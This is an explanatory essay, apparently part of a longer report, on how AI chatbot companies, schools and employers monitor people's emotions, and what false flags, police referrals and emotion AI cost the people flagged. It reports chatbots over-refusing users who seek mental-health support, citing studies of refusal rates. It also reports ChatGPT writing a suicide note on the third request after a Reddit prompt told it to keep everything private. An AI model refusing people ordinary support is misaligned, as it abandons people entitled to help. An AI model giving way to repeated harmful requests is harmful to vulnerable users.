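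The looser referral rule probably slows reviewers down. They can quickly check whether someone has named a victim, a weapon and a date, but need much longer to decide whether a rambling, miserable, intermittently violent conversation amounts to an imminent risk, and two careful reviewers may disagree. A team that already can't keep up will have to leave cases waiting or rush them. Waiting delays help for anyone in real danger, and rushing makes reviewers more likely to rely on whatever stands out, such as how angry the writer sounds.

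OpenAI reserves its in-depth investigations for "a limited subset of cases", so an ordinary reviewer first decides which cases to pass on. Expert advice doesn't help with the cases that reviewer screens out.

### Measures that stop short of the police

AI companies handle most worrying conversations without involving the police, and often without involving any human. Since September 2025, for example, ChatGPT has been able to switch emotional conversations to a different model. The argument for switching is that models differ greatly in how well they handle a crisis, and a person in despair should get one of the better ones.

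OpenAI meant the switch as a welfare use, but many users disliked it and felt it as enforcement. Some had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, an older model that they found warmer, and complained that ChatGPT was switching them to another model mid-conversation without telling them. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, replied that the system chooses a model for each message, that the switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will identify the model if asked. This doesn't resolve the main complaint, because people have to suspect a switch before they think of asking. Someone who mentions a dead parent and gets a noticeably cooler reply may well conclude that they are being punished for being sad.

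The measures of 30 October 2026 are aimed at violence and include giving stricter answers, ending chats and pausing accounts. OpenAI said they would start to reach users within weeks.

Some of the new limits don't require any judgement about the user. Constantin reported that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attacker used and how he got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. They will frustrate historians and crime writers, who can find much of the material elsewhere. But because they treat calm and distraught users the same way, nobody can evade them by sounding cheerful.

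The rules for teenagers depend on age instead of mood. OpenAI is restricting practical information about weapons and security systems for users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. Software estimates their age from signals such as behaviour, and Bot Mutiny pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for how often it mistakes adults for minors. Those adults can prove their age in a few minutes through Persona, an outside age-verification company, but there is no equivalent way for people to prove that they are not dangerous.

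Ending a chat is the most doubtful of the October measures. It stops ChatGPT from reinforcing an obsession, which helps if the chatbot has been agreeing with everything the user writes. But it also leaves a person who is thinking about killing someone alone with the thought, when a good reply might have calmed him or persuaded him to call somebody. A pause also makes OpenAI lose track of him. After the Tumbler Ridge shooter was banned, she kept using ChatGPT through an account that the company did not know was hers. OpenAI says it is working with violence-prevention experts on these interventions, and it has acknowledged that it is still learning when and how to intervene.

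### Other companies

OpenAI has explained its referrals in more detail than its competitors, partly because it had to after Tumbler Ridge. Some of the apparent differences between companies therefore reflect how much each has disclosed.

Anthropic's public protocol on suicide and self-harm includes no criteria for calling the police. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. OpenAI, by contrast, now treats signs that a user may be close to violence as a reason for ChatGPT to end the conversation. Neither company has published evidence that its approach reduces violence.

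Google and Meta rely on broader rules that they wrote for email, search and social networks. Google has long allowed itself to give information to the authorities when it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. Its examples include bomb threats, school shootings and suicide prevention, so its rule is wider than the one OpenAI described in August 2025, when OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Meta has said it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Both rules leave open how a company should treat a long private conversation with a chatbot, where there is no human recipient who could feel threatened and report it.

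In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats with those characters. The company therefore has fewer conversations with troubled teenagers to interpret, but the ban also excludes the large majority who were in no trouble.

These differences allow someone who is trying to avoid detection to choose the company with the least scrutiny. They also limit what a ban can achieve, because someone whom OpenAI bans can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor will presumably know nothing about that person.

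## What does a wrong flag do to a vulnerable person?

How readily a company should act on a flag depends on how much a mistake would harm the person flagged. Most people whom a chatbot company wrongly flags will only get a refusal, a stiffer reply or a helpline number, and many will shrug it off. The harm is usually greater when the response goes further, and worst when it ends in an arrest or a locked psychiatric ward. Monitoring can also hurt people it never flags, if knowing about it stops them from asking for help.

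### Refusals

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. One told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him much more than it did when he was young, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. One professional thought a person who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

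The average ratings were milder than these stories. Participants read examples of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the middle of the scale. Together, the two groups rated the short-term impact at 3.49 and the long-term impact at 4.07, so they expected much of the hurt to fade. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, and typical refusals may be less upsetting.

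The effect depends largely on whether the person can use the help the chatbot suggests. One man, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. A disabled woman found suggestions such as taking a walk outside worse than useless. The study had few participants, all American volunteers, so it can show what kinds of harm refusals do but not how common each kind is.

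In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to engage with someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. They gave eight models roughly 3,200 social-media posts about suicide or self-harm. Another model judged whether each reply engaged with the writer and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. A reply that only referred the writer to a helpline counted as a refusal.

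Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the source, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 19%. Most of the other models almost never refused. Nearly all eight models were small or old, so someone who uses a leading chatbot is unlikely to meet refusals at rates near the highest of these. Faulty replies were much more common than refusals. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model.

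The researchers then told the models which suicidal themes each post contained, roughly the information a flag provides. Refusals fell, but on the Reddit posts, four of the eight models gave significantly more faulty replies and none gave significantly fewer. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals dropped from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On other posts, some models began to invent support services or send people to the wrong ones, and to recommend drastic steps the situation did not call for.

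Instructions on how to reply worked much better. When the models received a protocol that the team had developed with clinicians, faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often did so less. With both the protocol and the labels, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. The team had also adapted the list of faults used to mark the replies, so the improvement may partly reflect instructions that matched the marking scheme. Even so, a company that gets better at detecting distress without improving its replies could easily make things worse for the people it flags.

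The study also suggests why a model might turn away someone who is only asking for comfort. Goel and colleagues compared models' internal activity on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide. They used the average difference as a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In the two models that refused most, deleting this pattern almost eliminated outright refusals of suicidal posts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore also make it more likely to turn away suicidal people. But deleting the pattern also made faulty replies more common in five of six comparisons, so removing the refusals would not be enough.

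The tone of a refusal matters too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had another model classify the replies. About 40% of the refusals on suicide and self-harm took a "negative stance", meaning they presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. This was the lowest rate among the study's five groups of harms, and these refusals also contained the most empathy and apology. The models had evidently learned to be gentler on this subject, but clinical guidance recommends not judging people who self-harm at all.

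The researchers worry that such replies deepen shame, which is plausible, but they did not test this on users. The requests in their study were harmful ones that a model should generally refuse, so the 40% does not measure how often models scold someone they misunderstood.

Sympathy can also be insulting. One model declined to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife and added that a user with thoughts of harming others should see a mental-health professional. That advice might help a man who is thinking of stabbing somebody, but a crime novelist would see that she had been mistaken for a potential attacker.

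If a chatbot told the woman writing late at night that she was a bad person for asking about her boss's email, the conversation could end before she had a chance to say why she can't sleep.

### What schools have learned from alerts

For years, American schools have used software that alerts adults to pupils' private writing. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, was monitoring about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts when Bryan and Lurye (2025) investigated it in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. Its software scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts, day and night. Gaggle's staff review whatever it flags and alert the school if they think the problem may be serious. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites research showing that most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring for risks of harm, while pupils have mixed views.

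The monitoring software Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed the district's records for the Associated Press and found that officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts as non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. In one case, the software flagged a pupil who was editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In another, it mistook a photography class's pictures for nudity, and the pupils had to explain themselves in the principal's office.

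Human reviewers missed these mistakes, if Gaggle followed its usual procedure. But more than a third of the alerts concerned something officials considered real, partly because the software looks for problems that are common among teenagers, such as bullying and self-harm.

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging violations of their privacy and press freedom. Student journalists had negotiated an exemption to protect their confidential material, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured it. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district has since switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, and that a jury is due to hear the case in January 2027.

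A false alarm can be fairly harmless if it leads only to a conversation with a kind adult. In Vancouver, Washington, where Gaggle flagged about one pupil in ten within a year, the principal's office called in a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told reporters she was glad the school was being safe but it could be "a bit much". A counsellor in the same district said alerts gave her a chance to get to know pupils she had never met.

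An alert can also do harm when it is right about a pupil's distress. Vancouver's alerts may have revealed to staff that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for records about the software, it also accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, in which pupils had written about suicide, addiction and heartbreak.

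The most serious cases in Lurye's report involve the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. She replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and the police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Two years later, she was still terrified of meeting one of the officers.

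Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product, which is meant to catch problems before they reach the police. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. A supplier can design an alert to protect people's welfare and still have no control over how the recipient uses it. An AI company that alerts a parent, a school or the police is in the same position.

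Another case from Lurye's report is more like a chatbot referral because no school took part in the detection. A teenager in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and the police arrested her at school within hours.

The suppliers and many school officials argue that alerts save lives. Lawrence officials said that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor, who asked not to be named, called the software "good for catching suicide and self-harm" and said that families often hadn't known that anything was wrong. Near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking typed messages knowing that a staff member would read them. A former superintendent described this as the pupil's way of asking for help.

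These accounts are believable, and it would be surprising if so many alerts had never saved anyone, but nobody knows how many people they have saved. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which Bryan and Lurye cite, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no independent research shows that the software reduces suicide or violence. Vancouver's three-year contract cost about as much as employing one more counsellor, so the software's benefits should be compared with what that counsellor would have achieved.

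Detection also does little when adults fail to act. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received 168 alerts about harassment and 281 about suicide in the 2023–24 school year. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary pupil there, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

### Police visits and forced treatment

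A police visit can frighten someone badly even when the officers are kind. Tang and colleagues cite press reports of worse outcomes, in which families asked for help with a mental-health crisis, police came instead, and someone was harmed. They note that people in marginalised communities are especially at risk. We can't tell from news reports how often this happens, because uneventful visits rarely make the news, but the reports do affect what people are willing to risk. American crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send the police if they believe the danger is imminent. One user in the study avoids the 988 crisis line for this reason, so even the mildest response a chatbot can give, a helpline number, carries the threat of a police visit for her.

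The police may also take a person to hospital for a psychiatric evaluation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officers bring people in even when a relative or friend requested the evaluation. A doctor then decides whether the person is dangerous enough to hold against their will, initially for up to five days.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated how being held affects patients. They compared similar patients whose doctors differed in how readily they hold people. Which doctor a patient sees is close to chance, so this comparison avoids the bias in comparing held patients with released ones, since doctors hold the sicker patients.

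Forced hospitalisation made things worse for patients whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would not. It raised their chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and their chance of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. The most likely explanation is that some people lost their jobs or housing because they spent a few days in hospital. Patients earned less afterwards, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year.

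The estimates apply only to people whose cases were judgement calls, about 43% of those evaluated, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The estimates are not evidence that hospitals should release someone who is clearly about to attempt suicide.

deBoer criticizes the study in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, arguing that the patients who were held may still have been more severely ill, and that suicides and violent charges are too rare to measure reliably in a sample of this size. The first objection succeeds only if sicker patients ended up with stricter doctors, which the near-random assignment should prevent. The second is a good reason to treat "nearly doubles" as a rough estimate. Emanuel and colleagues call their findings preliminary, but the findings are still evidence against the idea that a person whose case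 is borderline can only gain from a few days under observation.

If a chatbot company loosens its rule for referrals, the additional people it refers will mostly be borderline cases. Someone who is obviously well will probably go home after the evaluation. A mistaken referral poses the most risk to someone who is miserable and whose condition is ambiguous enough for doctors to disagree about.

Forced treatment may also make people less willing to seek help later, but the evidence is mixed. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. That could be because doctors coerce the sickest patients. In Emanuel and colleagues' own data, hospitalisation did not meaningfully change how much outpatient care people used or whether they took their medication.

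The professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had seen trust break down. One said that clients often get upset when she has to act on their suicidal plans and tell her they will never confide in her again. She can hope to repair the relationship over the following weeks, but a company that reports a user and closes the account has no later sessions in which to repair it.

### What people stop saying

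People behave differently when they know somebody is watching. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes one of his own studies, in which some participants posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language after learning that researchers were monitoring their social media. He gives no figures, so the effect could be small.

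After a pupil in Owasso found out about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her periods. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor observed that pupils find a workaround when they realise the software is flagging them. They may turn to a friend or another device and lose little, or they may turn to nobody. Monitored workers also learn to hide what they feel.

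Researchers can study a much more serious version of this in psychotherapy. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him briefly detained, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. The Supreme Court of California ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states then passed *duty-to-warn* laws. Some require therapists to warn the victim or the authorities, while others only permit them to break confidentiality.

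The mandatory laws were intended to reduce killings, but the economist Griffin Edwards found in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011) that they appeared to raise homicides by about 5%. He classified each state's law and used a *fixed-effects* model, which compares the change in a state's homicide rate after its law changed with the trend in states whose law did not change. This removes any lasting difference between states, such as one always having been more violent. The published version, Edwards (2014), puts the increase at 0.4, presumably per 100,000 people a year.

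Edwards suggests that violent patients may hide their thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists may decline to treat them. In a 1993 survey, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

The result is suggestive, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. States did not adopt their laws at random. About half had one by 1986, while crime was rising quickly, and if drug markets or policing changed at the same time in the states that adopted the laws, the estimate could wrongly attribute the effects of those changes to the laws. Edwards reports that the finding survived several checks, including tests designed to expose a false result. But he had no data on what patients told their therapists, so the proposed mechanism is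 an inference.

A 5% increase in homicides is also very large for laws that affect only people who are in therapy or might seek it. Edwards cites an estimate from the United Kingdom that people with recent contact with mental-health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, homicides by people who were in therapy, or who avoided it because of the laws, would have had to rise by about half to produce a 5% increase overall. A smaller increase, or none, is easier to believe. Even no increase would be a problem for supporters of mandatory reporting, who expect it to save lives.

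Chatbots differ from therapists in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. A man who stops confiding violent thoughts to a therapist loses treatment that might have prevented a killing. If he stops telling ChatGPT, he may not lose any such treatment, and he might talk to a person instead. But therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality in advance, whereas a chatbot user may learn of them from a headline about somebody's arrest and assume that chats are reported far more often than they are. A suicidal user could then keep quiet for fear of a rule that OpenAI wrote for people who threaten others.

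### When only the chatbot knows

When monitoring misses someone in danger, that person can die. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, in the autumn of 2024 as her mental health declined. Her parents found her a therapist and doctors, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, tried to help her. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop.

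MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg used a prompt from Reddit to turn ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry, and told it about her suicidal thoughts. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, Rottenberg hid the depth of her suffering from her parents and her best friend, and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* reports that the prompt also instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

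Reiley's account makes it hard to conclude that companies should leave people's conversations alone. She thinks the chatbot made it easier for her daughter to hide, and that without it more of her daughter's despair would have shown in her relationships. If she is right, making people a little more hesitant to confide in a chatbot could sometimes save them. It could also leave them with nobody to confide in, and one death can't show which outcome is more common.

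Rottenberg said outright that she was having suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT recognised this, so the problem was not a failure to detect distress. Despite the instructions in the prompt, ChatGPT told her to seek professional support, make a safety plan and call 988. It gave this advice in a six-step list, which her mother thinks was easy to ignore.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who works with suicidal people, read the log for NPR. She would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, and told her that many people in her situation had found someone they could trust. The chatbot mostly answered whatever Rottenberg asked.

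ChatGPT should have firmly refused one of her requests, which was to write her suicide note. It declined twice, then wrote it the third time she asked. A caring response must include refusing such a request, however often and however sadly the person asks. The reason to refuse is the request itself, so it would have been just as wrong to write the note for someone who sounded calm.

Treating Rottenberg with suspicion would not have helped. She threatened nobody, so a system that treated her despair as a sign of danger to others would have been wrong. If it had made ChatGPT curter or closed her account, she could have taken the same prompt to another chatbot, as one user in Tang and colleagues' study did after ChatGPT turned her away. The case for enforcement has to rest on people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who killed others.

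Her death is a much stronger argument for telling someone close to her. She was living with two people who loved her and were already trying to help, and a short message to either of them might have saved her life. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which did not exist then, could have sent one only if she had set it up. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, calls the feature a small step in the right direction. She points out that a user can avoid it by switching to another account, and may feel worse if the person they nominate declines. She would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation instead.

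A company could go further and alert a suicidal adult's family without her consent. In Rottenberg's case, an alert would probably have been worth the betrayal she would have felt. For the pupil in Durham whose family was unsupportive, a similar alert made a bad situation worse. Software that correctly identified both as suicidal would still not show whether each had a supportive family, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask each person.

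## What has emotion monitoring done to workers?

Some employers already monitor their workers' emotions, and workers who know about it describe stress, distrust and a constant effort to seem cheerful. It is unclear how common these experiences are, because the most detailed accounts come from a handful of people. Even so, workplaces are the best-studied case of emotion monitoring. An employee can often see the consequences of a bad reading, such as a warning or a poor review, while a chatbot user may never learn that a classifier flagged her.

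### What employers want to know

For about a century, American employers have tried to find out what their workers feel, starting with interviews and surveys in the 1920s. Personality tests were common by the 1960s and lie detectors by the late 1970s. A 1988 law stopped most private employers from using lie detectors. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) traces this history and describes the software that came next, which infers emotions from webcam video, phone calls, messages or wearable sensors.

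Some of these systems prompt workers during a call, while others send reports to managers. Researchers have also built prototypes that give people feedback after meetings. *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (Roemmich, 2025) reports that vendors promote emotion software for hiring as a solution to inaccurate selection, poor fit and inauthentic candidates. Security departments may use emotion readings to look for "insider threats", meaning employees who might harm the company or their colleagues. This enforcement use relies on the same doubtful inference from mood to intent as the TSA's airport programme.

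Supporters expect emotion software to improve wellbeing, performance and safety and to reduce bias, as *Data subjects' perspectives on emotion artificial intelligence use in the workplace* notes. However, Roemmich and colleagues found the claimed benefits to organisations poorly supported by research. One industry forecast was that half of US employers would be using such software to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. The European Union now bans most emotion recognition at work.

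### Performing the right feelings

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Only six knew that their employer used emotion software. The other nine imagined that existing monitoring, such as security cameras, could also read their emotions. To avoid prompting complaints, the interviewers did not mention "AI" or "surveillance" unless the participant did, and left privacy questions until the end.

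The participants mostly thought that their feelings were none of their employer's business. "You don't pay me to have conversations about how I'm feeling," a teacher said. They accepted that an employer could expect professional behaviour. A social worker didn't mind staff surveys that asked how she felt, because she could decide what to disclose, but she objected to software that inferred her feelings without asking her.

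Many jobs already require people to produce or suppress feelings in order to show a particular emotion. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term *emotional labour* for this work in 1979. A flight attendant does it when smiling at a rude passenger. Software can check for that smile all day, while a human supervisor can check only occasionally.

One customer service representative said that when the software rated her as not perky enough on a call, it sent her a whispered prompt to smile more, adding "you got this!" She had to stay upbeat even with customers who insulted her or refused her help because she was a Black woman. A Black healthcare aide, whose employer analysed her conversations with patients, told a similar story. Both women said they tried to use these encounters to change a racist's mind, which is admirable but a lot to ask of someone at work.

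Workers also used emotional labour to hide their feelings from the software. One school district analysed a teacher's voice and face during remote lessons. She disliked an automated lesson plan but had chosen not to say so. She worried that her expression would reveal her dislike, so she learned to control her face and lower her voice. The district used the readings to coach teachers on how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned them that they might not be rehired.

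If employees can lose their jobs for looking sad, they will hide their sadness, and the software will overestimate how happy they are. The employees who most need help would have the strongest reason to hide that they need it. This should worry anyone who wants accurate readings, including employers with good intentions.

Two of the monitored workers described pressure to control what they felt, which is worse than having to hide it. The teacher felt she wasn't allowed even to have negative emotions at work, because a bad day could lead to an investigation. The healthcare aide found the pressure to keep her feelings within limits "overwhelming". Roemmich and colleagues call this a chilling effect on felt emotion. It goes further than the effect of monitoring on the pupil in Oklahoma, who stopped searching for personal things on her school laptop but could still wonder about them.

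### When a reading counts against someone

Some emotion readings affected people's jobs. A call-centre worker said that a colleague's performance review used video-based emotion tracking, along with other data, and suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied. Managers then began to doubt whether the colleague could do the job. The employer had asked staff to consent to the cameras, but they felt they had to sign to keep their jobs, and one who did not sign had to leave.

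Even an apparently correct reading can harm a worker. A colleague of the healthcare aide was pregnant and hadn't told their employer. The software detected her low mood with patients, and when managers raised it, she felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. They eventually told her to improve or quit, and she tried to improve before leaving. A more accurate system would not have helped her, because the harm came from what her employer learned and what it did next. The project summary *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies* similarly reports that people found accurate readings uncomfortable and saw them as a threat to their agency.

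Incorrect readings are also a danger. Roemmich and colleagues cite a study in which leading measures of emotion failed to match what workers reported. A team leader at a factory said that people often misread her face as stern or upset when she was happy, and she expected software to make the same mistake. She could see a use for detecting tiredness around dangerous machinery, but she had doubts about detecting anger. She gave the example "I'm so mad I want to shoot someone," and added that this didn't mean she would do it.

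Her example shows why it is risky for an employer to record anger. The obvious remedy for tiredness is a break, which is fairly harmless. But an employer with a record of someone's anger may feel obliged to act on it, because if that person later became violent, a court might ask why the company did nothing. OpenAI has faced the same pressure since Tumbler Ridge. Errors would probably also affect some groups more than others, as the results for African American Vernacular English suggest.

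Managers can also use emotion readings to justify decisions they have already made. One participant, an audit manager, was speaking in favour of the technology when she recalled dismissing a woman without cause and thought that emotion data could have helped to "build a case" against her.

These interviews are good evidence of what can happen, but we can't infer much from them about how often it does. The six workers who knew about the monitoring were mostly in public-facing jobs, where employers already demanded cheerfulness, so it is hard to separate the software's effects from those of a demanding boss. The pregnant woman's employer, for example, might have pushed her out after a patient's complaint even without the software. The interviews don't include her employer's side, or anyone who benefited from the software. They also took place in 2021, before employers had today's language models,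 which might misread people less but can analyse far more of what they write.

### Which purposes people accept

*Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a manuscript by Roemmich and Andalibi that is under review, reports a larger survey with results more favorable to monitoring. In it, 300 adults chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and race rated their comfort with emotion software from 0 to 100. So did a separate group of 385 people who were of color, had experienced mental illness or belonged to a gender minority.

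Each participant rated 56 scenarios, which combined two settings (an employer or a healthcare provider), two kinds of data (facial images, or speech and text) and 14 purposes. Participants were told to assume that they had consented, and that the employer or provider would keep the information indefinitely but would not normally share it.

Average comfort was about 32.5 at work and 50 in healthcare, and was almost identical in the two groups. People were slightly more comfortable with speech and text than with images of their faces. The table shows how each purpose changed the representative group's comfort, compared with using the software to give the employer or healthcare provider general insights into people's wellbeing. Differences of less than about two points could easily be due to chance.

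| Purpose | At work | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Infer who is at risk of harming others | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Share data with academic researchers on mental health | +4.2 | −2.6 |
| Infer who is at risk of harming themselves | +3.2 | −0.3 |
| Infer the mental health of a group, not of individuals | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Develop a program, such as a chatbot, to provide therapy | +1.7 | −7.9 |
| Alert the employer or provider when someone needs support | +0.3 | −3.9 |
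| Assess job performance or overall health | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Infer an individual's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |

At work, people were most comfortable with emotion monitoring when it was used to identify colleagues who might harm others, and the second group agreed. This counts in favour of using it for enforcement. Workers who dislike having their moods read still want somebody to notice a dangerous colleague, and they appear to value that more than getting help themselves.

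The support is not strong, though, since average comfort with this purpose comes to only 38 or 39 out of 100 in the two groups. The wording also raised support, because it mentioned a benefit and, by design, no harms. Respondents did not have to weigh how many harmless colleagues the software would flag, or what would happen to them. Someone who reads "at risk of harming others" probably imagines being protected from an attacker rather than being mistaken for one. People might answer differently if they were told that nearly all the flags would be wrong.

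Trust mattered at least as much as purpose. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted their employer with sensitive information. Other things being equal, people in the representative group who trusted their employer 12 points more were about 6.5 points more comfortable, about as large a difference as the most popular purpose made. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company can't win acceptance just by announcing a good purpose.

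The survey also asked people to describe the benefits and risks in their own words. Respondents acknowledged that the technology could help, but feared it would worsen the problems it was supposed to solve. Some worried, for example, that being watched for signs of poor performance would make them perform worse. Some patients, however, hoped a reading might persuade a doctor to take their mental-health concerns seriously, which would be a considerable benefit to someone whom doctors have repeatedly dismissed.

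### Is there a right to emotional privacy?

Roemmich and colleagues propose the term *emotional privacy*, meaning privacy over one's emotions, for what these workers felt they had lost. It depends on a person being able to feel something without showing it. The teacher who kept a straight face about her lesson plan was relying on that ability, and the software was meant to detect the feelings she hid.

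The definition covers more than ordinary data protection does because it includes the inferred emotion as well as the recording. Engineers often protect only the recording. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers that offered technical remedies for the privacy problems of emotion software. Researchers treated the input, such as a face or a voice, as sensitive in 39 of them, but treated the inferred emotion that way in far fewer. A company could encrypt every recording of the pregnant woman's shifts and still tell her manager that she seemed unhappy.

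In her dissertation, Roemmich says her findings do not quite settle whether emotional privacy needs to be a separate right. She thinks a separate right could make the law clearer, but that existing rights could provide much of the protection if regulators judged each use of data by whether it damages people's basic capacities, such as their ability to reason, feel and form relationships.

In *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy thesis at Leiden University, Prégent (2026) argues for a moral right that protects *expressive ability*, the power to influence how readable your feelings are to others. Someone violates this right only by defeating that power, so that nothing you do with your face, voice or words makes a difference. Prégent doesn't claim a right to keep feelings secret, because people read one another's emotions all the time. If a friend notices that you are blushing, you have lost some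 privacy, but nobody has wronged you.

In one of Prégent's examples, a senior surgeon called Marie is going through a custody dispute and looks forward to concentrating on her work. In front of surprised colleagues, the hospital's emotion monitor announces that she is "not emotionally ready to proceed", suspends some of her authority and books her a wellbeing talk. Prégent assumes that the monitor is perfectly accurate, but argues that Marie is still wronged because she can no longer be a calm surgeon at work and an upset parent elsewhere.

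The most serious objection comes from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who first made it about security cameras and brain-reading devices. He argues that if it is acceptable for a neighbour to watch the street from a window, a camera that does the same thing can't violate privacy just because it is a camera. Applied to emotions, the argument would be that a machine only does what every attentive colleague does, perhaps a little better.

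Prégent replies that enough small improvements can turn one practice into another, as they turned the mobile phone into a pocket computer. A colleague who thinks Marie looks upset is only guessing, and Marie can correct the guess with a word or a smile. A machine that read emotions perfectly would make her smile useless. If everyone had such a machine, people could no longer be tactful, put on a brave face or hide a private sorrow in a meeting.

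This is a good answer for perfect machines, but Prégent assumes that they have crossed the line from one practice to the other, and existing software is nowhere near that line. The teacher could still lower her voice and control her face, so by Prégent's definition she may have kept her expressive ability, even though using it had become exhausting. Benjamin Goold and Annabelle Lever gave Ryberg a different reply that fits her case better. Both pointed to the power of whoever operates the cameras, and Goold also pointed to the ability to keep records. A neighbour watching from a window has no power to refuse to renew your contract. Ryberg was not persuaded that this makes the monitoring a wrong to *privacy*, and he may be right about the word, but it is still a wrong whether or not the machine is accurate.

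Even if the right exists, other interests can outweigh it. Marie's patients have an interest in a surgeon who can concentrate. If the monitor were perfect, a private message asking her to take an hour off might be justified, but the public announcement would not be.

### From employees to chatbot users

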